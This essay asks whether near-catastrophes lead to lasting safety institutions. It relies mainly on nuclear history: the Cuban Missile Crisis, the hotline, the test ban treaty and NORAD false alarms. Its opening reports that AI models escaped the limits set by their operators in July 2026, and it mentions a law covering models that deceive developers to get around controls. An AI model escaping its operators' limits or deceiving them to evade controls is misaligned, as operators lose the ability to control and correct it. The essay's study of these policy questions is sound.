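# Do near-catastrophes produce lasting safety institutions, and what does the record predict for AI?

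## What counts as a near-catastrophe and as a lasting safety institution?

Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have several times come close to using their weapons by mistake or during a crisis. A few of these close calls led governments to create new safeguards, but many others led to no agreement. Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a direct communications link (the "hotline") and a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

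In July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI escaped the limits their operators had set. Within ten weeks, the White House had reached a voluntary agreement with AI companies, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It is too early to know whether either will last. Earlier cases may give some idea, but only if "near-catastrophe" and "lasting institution" mean the same thing in every case.

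### Near misses and near-catastrophes

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005) traces "near miss" to aviation, where it means an "almost accident". The British Ministry of Defence's ASEMS glossary, *Definitions*, applies the term to an unintended event that could have caused harm but did not. This fits a dropped bomb or a faulty computer, but it fits a nuclear crisis less well, because leaders mostly intend what they do (they mobilise, blockade and threaten) and lose control only of where it leads. To cover both, a near miss can be defined more broadly as an event that could have caused great harm but, through luck or a safeguard, caused little or none. It is a near-catastrophe if the harm would have been a disaster on a national or global scale. Two airliners passing within metres of each other is a near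 miss, while a false report of incoming missiles that almost sets off a retaliatory strike is a near-catastrophe.

"Near-miss" is a loaded term, and both the US nuclear regulator and the industry object to it as pejorative. In *Nuclear Near-Misses*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, applies the term to every event at a nuclear power plant for which the regulator sends a special inspection team. A fixed rule like this at least limits how far either side can exaggerate or play down an event.

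AI has no such settled rule. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, in most cases require developers to report an incident only if it caused actual harm. SB 53 makes an exception for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Otherwise, an AI system could escape its limits without causing harm and never appear in an official record.

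### Four kinds of event

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used, with a cause for each. The causes differ a good deal, which affects what one would expect to happen afterwards.

In a crisis between rivals, two states are in open dispute and each step by one raises the pressure on the other. Examples are the Kargil crisis of 1999 and the standoff over Kashmir in 2001–02, both between India and Pakistan. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. In November 1979 the North American air defence command, NORAD, mistook an exercise tape for a real attack; in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning there; and in January 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket for a possible attack. An accident without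 mass harm is a physical failure, such as a dropped weapon or the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which by all accounts killed no one. Lewis and colleagues deliberately left weapons accidents out of their list, so the evidence on those has to come from elsewhere. Actual disasters, such as the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor in 1986, serve as a comparison with near misses. If disasters regularly lead to agreements and near misses seldom do, governments may be responding to the harm rather than the fright.

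This section separates crises from false alarms because they leave different people with a problem to solve. After a crisis, both governments remember what happened, and each has seen what the other might do. A false alarm can begin and end inside one country's computers. Its rival may read about it in a newspaper years later, or never, so the obvious remedy is a technical fix, such as a better chip, rather than a treaty.

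Some cases don't fit neatly into one of the four kinds. The Soviet misreading of a Western military exercise in November 1983 was partly a false alarm and partly a product of a tense year. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which Lewis and colleagues include because the chain of command broke down, fits none of the four well. They excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they judged that deliberate hedging by both sides drove it, not misperception, but another researcher could reasonably have included it. With only thirteen cases, four of them from October and November 1962, including or excluding one changes any percentage a great deal.

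### Four kinds of response

A safety institution is any standing arrangement meant to make a repetition less likely or less dangerous. Governments and companies have mostly reached for one of the following:

- A **crisis channel** is a standing link, such as a hotline, through which rivals can contact each other in an emergency.
- An **incident agreement** sets out how to avoid, report or handle dangerous encounters and accidents, and places no limit on weapons.
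- A **limitation treaty** caps or bans weapons or tests.
- A **domestic fix** is a technical or organisational change that one state or company makes by itself.

Limitation treaties require much more trust than safety measures a state can take alone. A state can install a new lock on its own warheads without asking or telling anyone. Under a limitation treaty, the state has to give something up and usually agree to verification, which is some way for each side to check that the other has done the same.

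Ranking the four by how much safety they bring would be wrong, because states disagree about which measures reduce the danger. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, gives the example of keeping fewer weapons ready to fire. Some governments think this lowers the chance of an accidental launch, while others fear that it would weaken deterrence and tempt an enemy to strike first.

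### Durability and speed

An institution is durable if it is still in legal force, is still in use, and has survived at least one later crisis or change of leadership. It must pass all three tests because any one alone can be misleading. A treaty can stay in legal force after everyone has stopped observing it. A practice with no legal basis can continue out of habit and then end suddenly. An arrangement that has operated only in quiet times, under the leaders who signed it, has not been tested much.

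A hotline counts as "in use" when both ends staff and test it, even if no leader picks it up. A test ban is in use when its members refrain from testing. Outsiders can confirm this only if they can detect tests. For a domestic fix, a standing order or a device still in place is the equivalent of legal force.

An institution can be durable without being effective. Lewis and colleagues are sceptical of the Moscow–Washington hotline, the best-known institution in the field. They think the popular picture of it gives an illusion that rivals can communicate when it matters, while the states concerned still distrust each other and rely on warning data that may be wrong. The hotline can still count as durable even if this criticism is right.

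Measuring how quickly an institution followed an event takes three dates, those of the event, the signature and the first operation. For the hotline, they are October 1962, June 1963 and the end of August 1963. The gap between signature and operation can be the larger part of the delay, and leaving it out makes the response look faster than it was. The US Department of Homeland Security, created after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, was legally established in late 2002 but didn't open until 2003. If an event was secret, the public's response can be timed only from when the news got out.

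### Policy windows and focusing events

Explanations of why a near-catastrophe might lead to any change usually start with the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people involved in health and transport policy and in 1984 published a book on how issues reach the top of a government's agenda. He argued that three "streams" run through politics more or less independently. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them, the problem stream is the recognition that something needs a policymaker's attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, the strongest of which are well thought out, technically workable and easy to put into effect. The politics stream is the surrounding climate, including elections and the public mood.

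A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide. Somebody has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. They may have promoted a solution for years before a suitable problem appears. This preparation helps because attention moves on quickly, and there is seldom time to design a solution from scratch after the alarm. The term "policy window" is now also used in writing on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely."

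DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that scholars who use Kingdon's framework share its vocabulary but not its definitions. They surveyed 334 studies that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. About two thirds of the studies they surveyed covered health, governance or the environment, while defence and foreign relations fell into a mixed remainder of 19%. Kingdon was also describing a single government. An agreement between rivals needs a policy window in two capitals at once and a proposal that both can sign, so such agreements should be rarer than new domestic laws after shocks of similar size.

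Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that gives a problem the push it often needs. Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to study, and in *After Disaster* he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects or could affect an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Near misses can qualify because they reveal possible harm, but many don't because the public doesn't learn of them when policymakers do. For example, a false alarm known only inside a command bunker is not a focusing event, however close it came to causing a war.

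The word "potential" matters too, because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have an effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after a single event.

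In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called his own early theory "rather mechanistic" for assuming that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer and so leads to learning. He now argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that they guarantee nothing and need "accompaniments", meaning ideas already in circulation. His most instructive case is Three Mile Island. Because the accident did no visible damage, supporters of nuclear power could present it to Congress as proof that layers of safety equipment had worked. Any near miss can be read as a success in this way, and psychologists have run experiments on when people do so.

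### Telling cause from coincidence

An agreement that followed an event was not necessarily caused by it. Four questions help to judge whether it was, though the answer is usually not a clear yes or no.

*Had anyone proposed the measure before the event?* According to Birkland, most provisions of the Patriot Act, the American security law passed soon after September 11, were already on the political right's wish list. The attacks therefore explain when the law passed but not what was in it. On Kingdon's account this is the normal pattern, so an earlier proposal is no evidence against the event's influence, but it does mean that the event can be credited only with the timing.

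If decision-makers cited the event as a reason for creating the institution, that is weaker evidence of the event's influence than it looks, because politicians use whatever is in the news to justify projects they already favour. Minutes and private letters from the time deserve the most weight, followed by speeches and then memoirs.

To judge an accident's effect, we also have to check what else was pushing toward the same result. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland cites, judged the civilian nuclear option in the United States to be practically dead by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Many people believe the accident ended the growth of US nuclear power, and it would look that way to a historian who started the story in 1979.

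*Did similar events fail to produce a lasting institution?* People arguing from a favourite case tend to skip this question. If several false alarms brought the world about as close to war as one crisis did, and only the crisis led to a treaty, then closeness to disaster cannot fully explain the treaty. No two events are quite alike, though, and comparing a public crisis with a secret alarm tests the effect of publicity as much as the effect of danger.

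Passing all four tests does not show that anyone learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law is not proof of learning, since many laws only give existing programmes more money. A law may also pass before an official commission exists to investigate the event, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks.

### What the record leaves out

Secrecy distorts the evidence. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their thirteen cases may be all there are or a small part of a much larger number. Governments classify such events to protect military secrets, and perhaps also to avoid embarrassment. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea. The United States and Britain can look more accident-prone than other countries simply because they disclose more.

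A secret near miss could not influence the public or a rival government that never heard of it, but officials who knew might order a domestic fix and classify that as well. The known record therefore probably undercounts domestic fixes and probably exaggerates how often near misses lead to agreements, because the ones that led to nothing are easier to hide.

The other gap is harder to reason about. A near miss that became a nuclear war would have left no record of learning, and possibly nobody to read one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out a general version of the problem, mainly for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period and *Q* the probability that observers survive it. The probability that people alive today find the catastrophe in their past is then

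*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to about 0.09. Someone who took the record at face value would estimate the chance at one in eleven when it is actually one in two, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this is only half of the calculation. Given that we survived, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the observed rate. But surviving for so long is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, as they would for someone estimating a coin's bias from a long run of tosses. Thomas seems to be right about estimating frequencies. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the probability of eighty years without one would have been less than 2%, so our survival is evidence against a risk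 that high. It is only weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, because the probability would then have been about 45%.

The reply does not rescue the study of near misses, however, as one of Thomas's own examples shows. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack has learned almost nothing about the diet. If the researcher had picked these people at random when they were young, their long lives would have been good evidence. Anyone who collects near misses has likewise chosen cases because they ended well. Lewis and colleagues observe that individual judgement has so far favoured caution, often against protocol. That may be true and important, but they could hardly have found otherwise in a list of only those occasions when nobody used a nuclear weapon.

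## What did the Cuban Missile Crisis produce?

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2022), reports that during the crisis Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

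The hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within a year. Diplomats had been working on both since the 1950s, but the crisis may have created the will to finish them. The evidence for that is better for the hotline than for the treaty.

### Slow messages and hidden dangers

The two leaders communicated mostly through their embassies. The heading of the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) shows that a messenger brought Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy's telegram, which included an English translation, is marked 7 p.m. The Americans needed about twelve hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret the letter, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, an online history of the equipment; Allison gives eleven hours.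 Most of the delay seems to have come after the embassy finished translating.

By the next morning, Kennedy's advisers had barely prepared an answer, and a second, harsher letter had arrived from Moscow. Kennedy ignored it and answered the first. Publishing a letter had become one of the quickest ways to deliver it. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) shows that his officials gave the text to both the Soviet embassy in Washington and the press. Khrushchev's acceptance went out the next day in English over TASS, the Soviet news agency.

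Messages could mislead as well as arrive late. On 24 October Kennedy read an angry letter from Khrushchev about the blockade and concluded that the Soviet ships "are coming through". But Khrushchev had ordered them back before he sent the letter, and they turned around more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line, as Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) explains. A faster link would have delivered the letter sooner, but the letter would still have been misleading.

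Some of the dangers were plain to both leaders. Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed over the Chukotsk Peninsula in the Soviet far east. Kennedy apologised for the stray flight in his letter of 28 October, explaining that the pilot had made a navigational error while collecting air samples from Soviet nuclear tests.

Other dangers came to light only later. *Crises as Catalysts*, by the historian Jon Buchleiter, points out that American intelligence had failed to detect more than a hundred short-range nuclear missiles already in Cuba. At sea, American ships dropped depth charges on B-59, a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain thought war had begun and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused his consent. *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, a summary by the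 German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, presents the episode as an argument for direct communication between leaders. A hotline might have helped leaders explain a torpedo attack afterwards, but it could not have reached a submerged captain whom Moscow itself could not contact. The Americans learned how close he had come to firing only decades later, so the incident cannot have influenced what they did in 1963.

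### The hotline

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a 1958 conference of experts on the subject in Geneva reached no conclusion. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter calling for a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. The US military and the State Department objected, according to Electrospaces (2012), a website on communications systems. A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961 but did not persuade the military or the State Department, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*.

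Both governments nevertheless included the proposal in their disarmament plans, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a programme to the United Nations that included a study of "failure of communication" as a cause of war. The US draft treaty on general disarmament, submitted on 18 April 1962, called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. On 16 July the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft. Three months before the crisis, the two sides thus agreed on paper that their leaders needed better communications. But each had made the idea part of a plan for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not agree to it separately.

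After the crisis, the Americans separated the hotline proposal from the larger package. On 12 December 1962 they gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war through "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", which listed several measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union announced on 5 April 1963 that it accepted the hotline, according to Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). Negotiators signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, eight months after the crisis, and the hotline opened on 30 August. Crypto Museum gives 13 July as the opening date, but its own photograph caption dates the arrival of Soviet teleprinters at the Pentagon to 26 August, so Miller's date is more likely to be right.

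The "red telephone" of popular culture was a pair of telegraph circuits for written messages. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, the main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup and let the operators coordinate their work. The United States paid the rent for the cable between Washington and London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch between Moscow and Helsinki, and they split the cost of the rest.

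Washington wrote its hotline messages in English and Moscow wrote in Russian, so each had to supply the other with four sets of teleprinters. The receiving side translated the messages. Text gave both sides time to read carefully and think, whereas on a voice line leaders would have had to rely on an interpreter's first attempt at a sentence.

The operators encrypted messages with one-time tape. A machine combined each character of a message with a character from a tape of random symbols, and a machine at the other end used an identical tape to recover the message. If the symbols are truly random and nobody reuses the tape, an eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, because every possible text of that length fits the intercepted signal equally well. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other's capital. The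 cipher machines came from a Norwegian company, so neither government had to show the other its own machines.

On the first day the Americans sent "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which uses every letter and numeral. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the White House had none until 1967. The link still addressed the communication problems of 1962 by cutting out the embassies, the commercial telegraph offices and the repeated coding and delivery, though people still had to translate each message and decide what to do about it.

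It also asked very little of either government. Neither had to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or trust anything the other wrote.

### The test ban

The campaign for a test ban started with fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. The test, code-named Bravo, yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected eight. Radioactive debris fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. That year India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing, and non-nuclear states took up the cause. The three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents.

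In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and began treaty talks on 31 October.

Underground tests were the difficulty, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In January 1959 the American government announced that the two were harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. Soviet diplomats suspected a manoeuvre, and they turned out to be partly right about the science, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Air Force kept its work so secret that the mistake took years to find.

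American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev saw this as a way to let spies into the Soviet Union. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found that "we were in a relatively weak position". If he meant it, he feared what even an honest inspector would see, so better seismographs or more trustworthy inspectors would not have satisfied him.

The two sides therefore argued about how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s the Americans asked for about twenty and the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer in late 1961. On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three after all, believing that an American negotiator had named a figure between two and four. Kennedy's published reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963),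 said the negotiator had named eight to ten. By April 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev stayed at three.

The difference of four inspections that held up the treaty would have affected the chance of catching a secret test. The original American figure of twenty came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. If ten of those had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen sites at random, twenty visits would have had a 90% chance of including at least one test, seven visits a 53% chance and three visits a 27% chance. Inspectors could have improved their odds with any number of visits, though, by using intelligence reports to choose the most suspicious sites.

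The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to start with the quota. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told him in a joint letter of 15 April 1963 (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*) that they could not settle the number until they knew how inspectors would work. They called the disagreement an "impasse" and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. The first reports of Khrushchev's reaction were discouraging, and Kennedy told reporters that he was not "overly sanguine" (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper story of the time in the Papers Past archive). After six months, the crisis had brought the two sides closer together but had not produced a treaty.

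On 10 June, Kennedy tried again in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963). He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, announced that talks would soon begin in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Secret correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev had led up to the speech, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy still described the aim as a comprehensive ban, but within weeks the negotiators were concentrating on a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

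This removed the inspection problem. A test in the atmosphere spreads debris across borders, where any country can collect it with its own aircraft, so nobody needs to visit the site. Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space, underwater, and anywhere else if radioactive debris would drift outside the testing country's territory. Under that last clause, a badly contained underground test is also a violation that neighbours can detect.

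Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to people who wanted to keep testing. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were still arguing for a vigorous test programme "in all environments". Their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate, but they approved this one on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

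The compromise dated from April 1959, when Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. The Americans returned to the idea in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev refused to consider it until the late spring of 1963. Explaining the treaty therefore requires explaining why he changed his mind.

### Was the crisis the cause?

Allison treats the hotline, the test ban and the later arms-control treaties as consequences of what the two leaders learned in October 1962, above all that each had to accept limits on itself to get limits on the other. *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, by the historian Jacob Hamblin (2013), likewise argues that coming so close to disaster made the negotiators get serious. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, gives more of the credit for the test ban to Nehru and the non-nuclear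 states, but agrees that the crisis made it possible for the superpowers to act.

Letters from the time partly support the view that the crisis pushed the two leaders toward arms control. On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing disarmament, and Kennedy replied that they should give priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces both passages. In December Khrushchev argued that since they had resolved the Cuban crisis, they could surely solve the "far simpler question" of testing. But the two men were also bargaining through these letters, and they had been corresponding about a test ban before the crisis. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter about ending nuclear tests, is dated 28 September.

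There is a strong case that the crisis produced the hotline. The proposal already existed but had no powerful supporters. The military and the State Department had opposed it, and it had sat for months in disarmament plans that nobody expected to carry out. Then, during the crisis, both leaders suffered from exactly the problem it was meant to solve. Kennedy defended the line in June 1963 as a way to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". Concern about radioactive fallout had nothing to do with the decision, and neither China nor the spread of nuclear weapons does much to explain it. The governments might have set up a link eventually without the crisis, but they had little apparent reason to do so in 1963.

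The test ban is less clear, because several other pressures were pushing the same way.

Fear of fallout best explains the form of the treaty. The public objected to radioactive debris, and the treaty ended the tests that produced most of it. The two sides together had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the worry was fresh. In a study completed in 2001, American health agencies tentatively estimated more than 11,000 deaths from fallout in the United States. But the public had been afraid since 1954, and that fear alone had not brought Khrushchev to accept a partial ban.

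Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, mattered more to Kennedy. He warned in March 1963 that by the 1970s there might be "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, traces this concern in American discussions of a test ban back to the 1950s. The Soviet Union also feared proliferation, specifically that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. A ban that allowed underground tests was a weak safeguard against proliferation, since a new nuclear power could develop a bomb by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew this but "believed it was worth a try".

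The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing best. Their relations were breaking down in the first half of 1963, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow during the test-ban negotiations. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China, which was determined to build a bomb and would have to reject the treaty. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union might act jointly with the United States against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make the Chinese "more restrained". Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, argues that Kennedy wanted to take advantage of the split more than to make it worse. Either way, by the summer of 1963 Khrushchev had less to lose by offending Beijing than a few years earlier.

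The crisis probably added to these pressures. The best evidence that it moved Khrushchev is that he renewed his offer of inspections weeks after Cuba, before the final break with China, having withdrawn it in late 1961. However, the offer led to a misunderstanding and then a deadlock, and the treaty he eventually signed contained no inspections. He accepted a partial ban much later, when Kennedy's speech, the secret correspondence and the quarrel with China were all influencing him.

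Earlier crises had damaged the same negotiations. By the spring of 1960 the three powers had agreed on the outline of a treaty covering all but small underground tests, and planned to settle the rest at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, ending the chance of a settlement there. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev broke the moratorium and resumed testing. So a frightening confrontation does not by itself lead rivals to negotiate. The Cuban crisis may have been different because of how it ended. Both leaders had made concessions, both could claim to have kept the peace, and each had just seen that the other would rather settle than fight.

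Preparation also helped. Buchleiter describes how the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy's administration set up in September 1961, studied ways to make inspections less burdensome during the deadlock and worked out a limited ban that required no inspections. Its director told senators about this work in September 1962, a month before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba. The proposal was therefore ready before the policy window opened, which is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts.

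The crisis seems to have been the main cause of the hotline's timing and one of several causes of the test ban's. Public pressure and the Soviet split with China might well have led to a ban on atmospheric tests within a few years anyway. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not solve the inspection problem after Cuba, and negotiators had already failed to solve it for more than four years. If the two leaders had succeeded, there would be a stronger case that the crisis made the difference.

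### What did not change

The United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and kept testing. Burr and Montford argue that the Limited Test Ban Treaty helped both sides develop new weapons by making underground testing routine, and they see it as a public health success more than a brake on the arms race. The health benefit was incomplete because some underground tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders. American officials also suspected the Soviet Union of "technical violations". The two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" to avoid criticising each other in public over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

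France and China never signed the treaty. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980, while France held 50 in the South Pacific. The treaty therefore failed to stop China, the country Kennedy most wanted it to stop.

The crisis also did not lead either superpower to want fewer weapons. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 at its peak in the mid-1980s. The American stockpile, already far larger in 1962, kept growing until the later 1960s. Talks on a comprehensive test ban began in 1958, but a treaty was not adopted until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

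The two governments agreed to the measures that required the least sacrifice. They could communicate faster in an emergency, and they stopped a kind of nuclear testing for which they had a workable substitute. Little changed where safety would have required them to give up an advantage or allow foreign inspections.

### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

Allison and Buchleiter both link the crisis to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Allison also links it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

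The NPT can be traced partly to the Cuban crisis. Kennedy named proliferation as a priority in his letter of 28 October, and by December American diplomats were circulating a draft declaration against transferring nuclear weapons to other countries, which is included in the Office of the Historian's *December 1962*. But Ireland had been pressing the United Nations for such an agreement since 1958, and the Chinese test of 1964 gave both superpowers a newer reason to want one. They also had to resolve their dispute over sharing nuclear weapons with West Germany, which had little to do with Cuba. Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev out of office long before the treaty was ready. The crisis and the test ban probably made the NPT easier to negotiate, by showing that the two sides could sign an agreement and keep it, but it seems too much to say that they caused it.

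The claim that the crisis led to SALT is weaker still. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* attributes the improvement in relations at the end of the 1960s to the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union's fear of China. The missile balance had also changed. In 1962 the Soviet Union was so far behind that a freeze would have locked in its inferiority, so its leaders had strong reason to refuse one. By 1972 it had built enough missiles to accept a limit. If the crisis contributed to SALT, it may have been partly by showing Soviet leaders the danger of being weaker, which led them first to build more missiles and only later to sign a treaty.

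## What followed nuclear false alarms and weapons accidents?

Apart from crises like the one over Cuba, the best-known nuclear near misses are four false alarms and three weapons accidents. The false alarms occurred in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and in Russia in January 1995. In the accidents, American aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro in North Carolina (1961), Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968).

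### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s, the United States detected the heat of missile engines with satellites and tracked the missiles in flight with radar. NORAD's computers in Colorado processed most of the data and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Other hot objects can look like missiles to a satellite, so officers often conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Higher-ranking officers joined only four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The last step, a conference that included the president, had never occurred.

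On 9 November 1979, screens at all the main command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. They could never reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

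The story reached the newspapers within two days. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought gratuitously insulting. The Soviet Union answered that its concern was natural, and the exchange seems to have ended there. The public and the Soviet government both knew about the near miss almost at once, but it still led to no agreement.

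The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it saw nothing, but SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines so that an attack would not catch them on the ground. The officers soon decided that the warning was false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

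NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly changing zeros to twos. On 6 June engineers reproduced the fault on the live system, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

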